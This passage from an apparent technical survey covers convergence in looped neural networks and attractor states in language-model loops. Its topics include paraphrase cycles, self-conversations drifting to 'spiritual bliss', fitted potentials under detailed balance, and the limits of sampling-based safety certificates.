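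They also fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B, a looped language model with 1.4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro-1.4B | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

STARS improved both the best accuracy and the accuracy with extra loops. But the model still lost almost nine percentage points between the fourth loop and the eighth, so it had not settled by the fourth. The penalty also doesn't prove stability, because it uses a rough one-step estimate of the spectral radius at states visited in training. Even an exact value would only describe states very close to a fixed point. Farther away, a small spectral radius allows large temporary growth. For example, the matrix with rows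 (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but its first application can stretch a vector about tenfold.

*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović et al., 2026) starts from a condition that guarantees convergence. Let λ be the largest factor by which one pass through the layers can increase the difference between two states, and let α be the factor by which the model scales the result before the next pass. If αλ is below 1, differences shrink on every pass and the loop always converges. With αλ = 0.9, the change per pass falls to 1% of its initial size within 44 passes.

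The trained model does not necessarily meet this condition, and on some inputs its state oscillated. The researchers added damping, which moves the state only part of the way to its next value. If an error changes by a factor of −1.2 on each pass, it flips sign and grows. Moving halfway changes the factor to ½ × (−1.2) + ½ = −0.1, and the error quickly disappears. Damping does not change the fixed points. The program stops when a further pass would barely change the state, but also when damping has made the steps too small to continue, so stopping does not prove that the model has settled. *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026), which starts from the same convergence theorem, also describes ensuring contraction in practice as non-trivial.

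*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) defines a model's output as the fixed point of a looped network. In its Attractor Models for language, an ordinary transformer proposes an output, and a smaller looped network refines it until a numerical solver finds a fixed point. In a small version with 60 million parameters, the solver converged for 99.7% of tokens.

The next table compares small models on two sets of difficult puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model are earlier looped designs without an explicit fixed-point solver.

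| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Attractor Model | 7 million | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Model of Movahedi and colleagues | 7 million | 94.2% | 87.0% |

The results depend strongly on size and training details. The small Attractor Model did much worse than the Tiny Recursive Model, but the Tiny Recursive Model fell to 0% on both tasks when Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad enlarged it to 27 million parameters. When Movahedi and colleagues tried to reproduce the 91.4%, they got 71.4%. Their own model's advantage may not come from settling either, because a version with normalization placed differently came equally close to fixed points but stopped improving with about half as much computation.

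*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that settling and accuracy can go together. The researchers trained looped models from random starting states, with noise added along the way, and measured how much one more iteration would change the state. The smaller this change, the more accurate the model. Models trained with at most 16 iterations kept getting more accurate up to more than 1,000 iterations. When the researchers also ran many random starts and selected among the results by how well they had converged, the model solved 99.8% of Sudoku-Extreme and 93.0% of a set of mazes that each have a single solution.

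### Stable wrong answers and unstable right ones

Convergence is a useful sign of a correct answer only if training has put the right answers at the attractors. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that training had often failed to do this in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. On some hard Sudoku puzzles, the state converged to a fixed point that decoded to a wrong solution. On others, it stayed near such a point for many passes, then suddenly jumped to the correct solution.

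In one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped a correct and an incorrect attractor, and states usually moved toward whichever was closer. They also counted rule violations in the decoded grids, one for each extra copy of a digit in a row, column or box. The incorrect attractor was a shallow local minimum of this count, and on a straight path to the correct one the count rose slightly before falling to zero. The worse plan in the two-plan Hopfield network is stable for the same kind of reason. Ren and Liu caution that the count need not be what the model minimizes.

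The model also did not always keep a correct answer. When Ren and Liu gave it nearly complete grids, with only one row or even one cell missing, it reached and kept the correct solution only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it found the solution in the first passes and then replaced it with a wrong one. The model had trained only on very hard puzzles, so its training had rarely required it to leave a finished grid unchanged. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. Combining this change with repeated attempts on relabeled puzzles and with several saved versions of the model raised accuracy to 96.9%.

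Huang and colleagues observed a similar range of cases. Some puzzles had one broad basin around the correct solution, some had competing correct and incorrect attractors, and some had no correct attractor at all. In the last case, neither more loops nor more random starts can help, but the result would still count as a success if judged by convergence.

Even their models do not always settle. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) shows one maze on which the model's state cycles and its answer alternates between right and wrong. The paper proposes averaging the output scores over many passes. If the correct answer leads its rival by 3, −1 and 1 points at the three states of a cycle, the model's answer is wrong at the second state, but the average lead is 1 point, so the averaged answer is right. Averaging made answers more stable and often more accurate. In some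 settings, models trained this way settled less often than the originals and were still highly accurate. A certificate for such a model would have to cover the long-run average of its outputs, since no single resting state determines the answer.

### Does provable settling cost accuracy?

The evidence of lower accuracy comes only from particular constraints. In small networks, mostly on Sudoku, both symmetric weights and the multi-head conditions of Tomihari and Karakida lowered accuracy. Miyato and colleagues also found that symmetrized attention, as in the Energy Transformer, did worse on their reasoning task. These constraints guarantee an energy function, but a network can settle without them, so a different design might provably settle and lose less accuracy.

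The models of Huang, Movahedi and Yang and their colleagues suggest that training for stable fixed points can improve accuracy. None of these models is proven to converge, so they do not show how requiring a proof would affect performance. Parcae, a looped language model, comes closer to having such a proof because its design keeps the spectral radius of the recurrence below 1. In the experiments of Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, a Parcae model with 770 million parameters had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 12.5, compared with 13.1 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. But the ordinary transformer has no loop, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, and a bound on the spectral radius alone does not prove that a nonlinear network converges. A proper test would train two looped models of the same size to completion, one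 with proven convergence and one without, on several kinds of task.

Any network that computes its answer in a single pass can be turned into a loop that provably settles, without changing its answers. If g is the network, the loop z → ½z + ½g(x) halves the distance between z and g(x) on every pass, so z settles at g(x) from any start, and |z − g(x)|² is a valid energy function. Any loss of performance from requiring provable settling must therefore occur in loops that do much of the computation themselves. Such loops matter for hard puzzles, since Huang and colleagues found that single-pass networks with up to 64 layers solved at most 2.6% of Sudoku-Extreme.

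The language versions of Attractor Models are closer to the trivial loop. After training, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the solver with little loss, because the transformer's first proposal was already near the fixed point. A proof that the loop converges would then cover only a small final correction, not the transformer that makes the proposal.

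## Observation: attractors and fitted potentials in language models run in loops

Looped networks repeat a calculation before they answer, but a language model can also run in a loop after it answers, with a program feeding each answer back as part of the next input. Agents and pairs of chatbots in conversation work this way. Such loops often drift toward similar endings from different starting points, and researchers call these endings attractors. Nobody knows an energy function for these loops, so the evidence comes from watching many runs and, in one study, from fitting a function to the observed transitions.

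### What "attractor" means for a loop of text

The loop consists of a model and an update rule, which determines what the model reads at the next step. The rule might append each output to the transcript, replace the old text with it, or keep only the last few pages. Changing the rule can change where the loop ends up, even if the model stays the same.

The loop is also random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token and the program draws one, so the same text can have many continuations. The model's input may also include earlier messages, so two loops with the same latest message can continue differently. A loop therefore has only some probability of ending in a given way, unlike a ball in a bowl, which always ends up in the same hollow from a given start. "Attractor" here means that many runs end in similar texts within the observed number of steps.

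Researchers usually measure similarity by passing each text through a second model, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) defines an attractor as the average embedding of a stretch of the run in which each embedding stays close to the previous one and to the average. This definition does not require the loop to return to the attractor after a disturbance.

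Tacheny ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 50 steps, starting from a sentence about the power of music. When told to make the sentence slightly more natural, the model produced successive texts with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means the same meaning. When told to summarize the text and negate its main idea, it produced texts with scores mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and no stable cluster formed. The instruction clearly affected the results, but Tacheny reports only one run for each. The rewriting run had five, two or one attractors, depending on how much spread a cluster could have.

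### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then paraphrase their own paraphrases, for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two versions rather than drift farther and farther from the original. In one example, GPT-4o-mini switched between writing that a rule "serves as a safeguard" and that it "acts as a protection".

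Wang and colleagues compared the wording of each paraphrase with the one from two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. Paraphrases from successive rounds differed more than those two rounds apart, so these scores don't just reflect texts that had stopped changing, which would also score 1.

The likely reason is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so A may be the model's most probable output when it rewords B. When the model also received the previous version and had to write something different from both, the loop went through three versions instead of two. The cycle length thus depended on how much history the update rule kept.

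The alternation persisted when the prompt varied at random and when four models took turns. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. However, the researchers generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

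These results are compatible with Tacheny's rewriting loop, which appeared to settle. A loop that alternates between two wordings with the same meaning stays at one point when researchers compare meanings, but forms a cycle when they compare the exact text.

### Conversations between copies of a model

Interest in these loops grew in 2025, when Anthropic published its tests of Claude Opus 4. The company connected two copies of the model and gave them little instruction beyond saying they were free to do as they liked. The copies usually began by discussing consciousness, then thanked each other at length, and by the thirtieth turn were mostly exchanging spiritual phrases, emojis or empty space. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, on average 96 times. Anthropic named this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had emerged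 without intentional training. Claude also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

The pattern appears in some models besides Claude, but not in all models. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had each of seven models hold five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself. Four (Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached the bliss state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

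The usual ending can also change from one version of a model to the next, so a finding about one version is weak evidence about its successor. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes a repetition of the experiment from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview. *Section 7*, another part of the summary, reports that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation instead of bliss.

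In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with copies of themselves and with one another. Debates between copies started out alike, then drifted to regions of the embedding space that differed by model. The same happened when the copies had no assigned sides. Repeated runs of some debates ended in similar regions.

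Their numerical measure of separation is less convincing than these repetitions. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence of separate regions. But the average squared distance includes the spread of both models' endpoints, so two models with identical endpoint distributions would score 2. Four of the eight reported scores are below 2.

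When different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about 27% of the way toward its partner's usual ending, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%, though GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one reported pairing. Claude Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

### How far a disturbance carries

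In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Pawel Kaplanski ran GPT-4o-mini in 30-step loops that added each output to the transcript, inserted text into some of the runs, and sorted the endings into clusters. Two undisturbed runs with the same start ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Inserting about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences, was enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run, provided the text fitted in with the transcript. With 400 tokens, the rate was only 67%, so the inserted text added at most 32 percentage points.

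How long a change lasted depended on what the loop kept. The table shows how many runs left their cluster right after the insertion and were still outside it at the end, and how many of those were still in the cluster they first moved to.

| What the loop kept | Inserted text | Still outside the old cluster | Still in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 tokens | 36% | 16% |
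| Whole transcript | 400 tokens | about 50% | under 50% |
| Whole transcript | 1,500 tokens | 75–80% | 51% |

With limited memory, the inserted text dropped out of the transcript within 10 to 15 steps. Under a rule that replaces the old text with the new, almost every run changed clusters, but only because the inserted text became the entire state. When Kaplanski showed the model the text for one step without saving it as the next state, 12 to 32% of runs changed clusters. The same model can therefore look fragile or robust depending on the update rule. These numbers come from one small model, and a repetition used another from the same company.

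### Detailed balance

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, looked for something closer to an energy function. Their agents keep only a short state, such as a word or a formula, which a language model turns into the next state. The probabilities for the next state therefore depend only on the current one.

Such a system satisfies detailed balance if, in the long run, it moves from any state to any other as often as it moves back. Let π(f) be the share of time it spends in state f, and P(g|f) the probability of moving from f to g. The condition is

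π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g).

Here is an example with three states. Each row gives the probabilities for the next step.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the long run, this system spends 60% of its time in A, 30% in B and 10% in C. In 100 steps, it moves from A to B on average 100 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 times, and from B to A 100 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 times. It also averages 6 moves each way between A and C, and 3 each way between B and C.

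Detailed balance allows us to give each state a potential V such that

ln [P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g).

If we set V to 0 at A, it is ln 2 = 0.69 at B and ln 6 = 1.79 at C, so the states where the system spends more time have lower potentials.

Now suppose the system circles from A to B to C and back to A, with probability 0.6 for each step forward and 0.2 for each step backward. The potential would have to fall by ln 3 ≈ 1.10 at every forward step and still return to its starting value after three steps, which is impossible. The two-unit network that cycled forever had no strict energy function for the same reason.

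Even when detailed balance holds exactly, the potential is not a Lyapunov function. From A, the first system moves to a state with a higher potential on 30% of steps, and the average potential rises from 0 to 0.32 in a single step. The probability of each state does settle, however. If the system starts in A, its probability of being in A falls from 1 to 0.7, 0.63 and 0.609 over the first three steps, and approaches 0.6.

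### Fitting a potential to observed transitions

Song and colleagues estimated the potential with a principle of least action. They chose the values of V that minimize

S = Σ P(g|f) exp(−[V(f) − V(g)]/2),

where the sum runs over all transitions. A move to a higher potential adds more than its probability to S, and a move to a lower one adds less. For A and B alone, with d = V(B) − V(A), the sum is

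0.2 e^(d/2) + 0.4 e^(−d/2).

It is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives d = ln 2, the correct value. If detailed balance holds, the same choice of V balances every pair at once. S is convex, so a search for its lowest value cannot get stuck at a higher local minimum.

The method returns a potential whether or not detailed balance holds. It gives all three states of the circling system the same value, which hides the circulation. Song and colleagues therefore checked how well differences in the fitted potential correlated with the logarithms of the observed ratios.

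In one task, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on), such as ATTITUDE, and had to produce another such word. In a larger task, an agent with several models proposed formulas to fit a dataset, producing 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas. For comparison, the researchers scrambled the transitions' destinations to destroy any detailed balance, and simulated other transitions that satisfy it exactly.

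| Task | Model | Pairs of states | Correlation | Scrambled | Simulated balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Several | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words with a letter sum of 100 | GPT-5 nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Numbers with a digit sum of 15 | Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | Qwen2.5-72B | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Meaningless random strings | GPT-5 nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

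The formula agent came close to detailed balance, while the five-letter words clearly deviated from it. The random strings show that detailed balance does not hold automatically. In the letter-sum and formula tasks, the ratios also roughly canceled around triangles of states, as detailed balance requires.

However, the correlations include only pairs of states with moves in both directions. The formula data contained another 18,935 pairs with moves in only one direction, most of which occurred just once. This group would include any decisive improvement that the agent never reversed. The researchers could check only whether these moves were compatible with the fitted potential, and most were.

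A search for an explicit formula for the potential also found one with 49 parameters. Among 9,769 transitions with probabilities above 5%, about 70% lowered this potential and 26% raised it. Because some transitions raise it, the potential describes a tendency but could not confine the agent to a region of states.

The potential also depends on the agent's design. Suppose an agent generates ten candidates and accepts a state only if at least seven of them agree on it. When the original probabilities are small, this rule multiplies all differences in potential by about seven, even though the model is the same.

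### States that nobody visited

A direct estimate of the potential difference between two states requires observed moves in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated only five different valid words in 20,000 attempts at the letter-sum task. It received BUZZY as a starting word more than 3,000 times but never produced it. The data therefore show that BUZZY has a high potential but not how high it is.

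The model produced TURKEY only after BUZZY, so the calculation made TURKEY's potential infinite as well, which seemed to exclude it as a state. But when Song and colleagues started the same model from 100 varied words and ran it for ten steps each, TURKEY was its second most common word, with 16.6% of valid outputs.

The 49-parameter formula gives values for formulas that the agent never proposed. These values are extrapolations and would be least reliable for states very unlike those in the data. Such states may include the ones a certificate most needs to exclude.

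A high potential, even an accurate one, would mean only that the system rarely visits a state. In the three-state example, C has the highest potential, and the system still spends a tenth of its time there. GPT-5 nano generated 645 words, and 630 of them formed a group in which the observed moves lead from every word to every other. A loop that followed those moves for long enough would visit all 630.

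### A goal or a habit of the text

A conversation that tends to reach the same ending from many starting points despite disturbances is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, but the model isn't necessarily trying to reach that ending.

Claude described the bliss conversations as positive and joyous when Anthropic showed it transcripts of them. In *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online discussion of possible explanations, one participant took this as evidence that Claude prefers the state. Another replied that calling a state joyous is different from steering toward it, and that Claude would probably describe many other states the same way.

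In another of Anthropic's tests, the copies could end the conversation, and they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage. This is stronger evidence that they weren't trying to reach that stage, because we would expect them to have continued if they were.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that a small bias in the text could produce the same ending without any goal. Each copy reads a slightly spiritual message and writes a slightly more spiritual one. If every reply made a theme 20% more prominent, a theme that took up 0.1% of the first message would take up about 24% after 30 replies. This explanation also fits the differences between models, since each model would amplify its own biases. But it remains a hypothesis because nobody has shown which bias grows in these conversations or why.

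Other endings can look more like a purposeful project. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that drafted a "Growth Contract", revised it to version 3.1, and asked each other for personal details that neither could supply. The copies were continuing a familiar kind of work, though they had no one to do it for.

Returning to the same cluster after a disturbance is not strong evidence of a goal either. In Kaplanski's experiments with 400 inserted tokens, more runs stayed away from their old cluster when the loop kept the whole transcript than when it discarded the disturbance. At least some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from discarding the disturbance.

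A fitted potential has the same limitation. If someone wanders through a house by picking a door at random in each room, their movements satisfy detailed balance, and the potential is lowest in the room with the most doors. Song and colleagues suggest that the potential may reflect how far a model perceives a state to be from the goal. But in the formula task, where the agent's purpose was to fit the data, states with low potentials did not necessarily fit it better.

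The evidence shows recurring tendencies in the text but does not establish a goal. A better test would change which actions lead to the ending. For example, researchers could delete all spiritual words from the messages and see whether the copies find other ways to express the same ideas, and whether they do so more often than in conversations about other topics.

The absence of an attractor would not show that a system has no goal. An agent that always books the cheapest flight may write different text on every run because prices and websites change. Its transcripts would not converge even though all its bookings would serve the same goal.

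### Why more samples do not become a proof

If none of 200 independent conversations ends in a harmful way, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful endings is below about 1.5%. At a rate just below that, a service with a million conversations a day could have almost 15,000 harmful ones daily.

Longer runs make the problem worse. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a harmful sequence, a 30-step run has a 0.3% chance of containing one. A test of 200 such runs would have a 55% chance of finding none. An agent that runs for 10,000 steps would have a 63% chance of starting at least one. These calculations also assume that the test resembles actual use.

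Even an unlimited number of samples could not show that a rare output is impossible. Under ordinary random sampling, a language model gives every token some positive probability, so it can produce any text within the length limit. A certificate for the model's text could therefore at most bound the probability of a forbidden output, unless a separate program blocks it.

Once an agent can use tools, the text is also only part of its state. Song and colleagues define the state as everything the agent retains, which can include files and the results of calls to other programs. They note that detailed balance may fail when an agent interacts heavily with its environment. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The probability of returning to the earlier state is then zero, so no finite potential can satisfy the detailed balance equation for the states before and after the action.

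Memory has a similar effect. An agent may save a note to a file and read it again after the original message has left the transcript. Two agents with identical transcripts can then behave differently because their files differ, and a disturbance that seems to have disappeared can return. A test that records only recent text would not show the cause of either problem.

Adding other agents enlarges the state further. When Ko and Geiping had two different models debate, the models ended up off the straight line between their usual endings, by about 80% of the distance between those endings. Testing each model with copies of itself therefore did not determine where a mixed debate would end. Agents that can edit the same files or send one another instructions have many more possible interactions.
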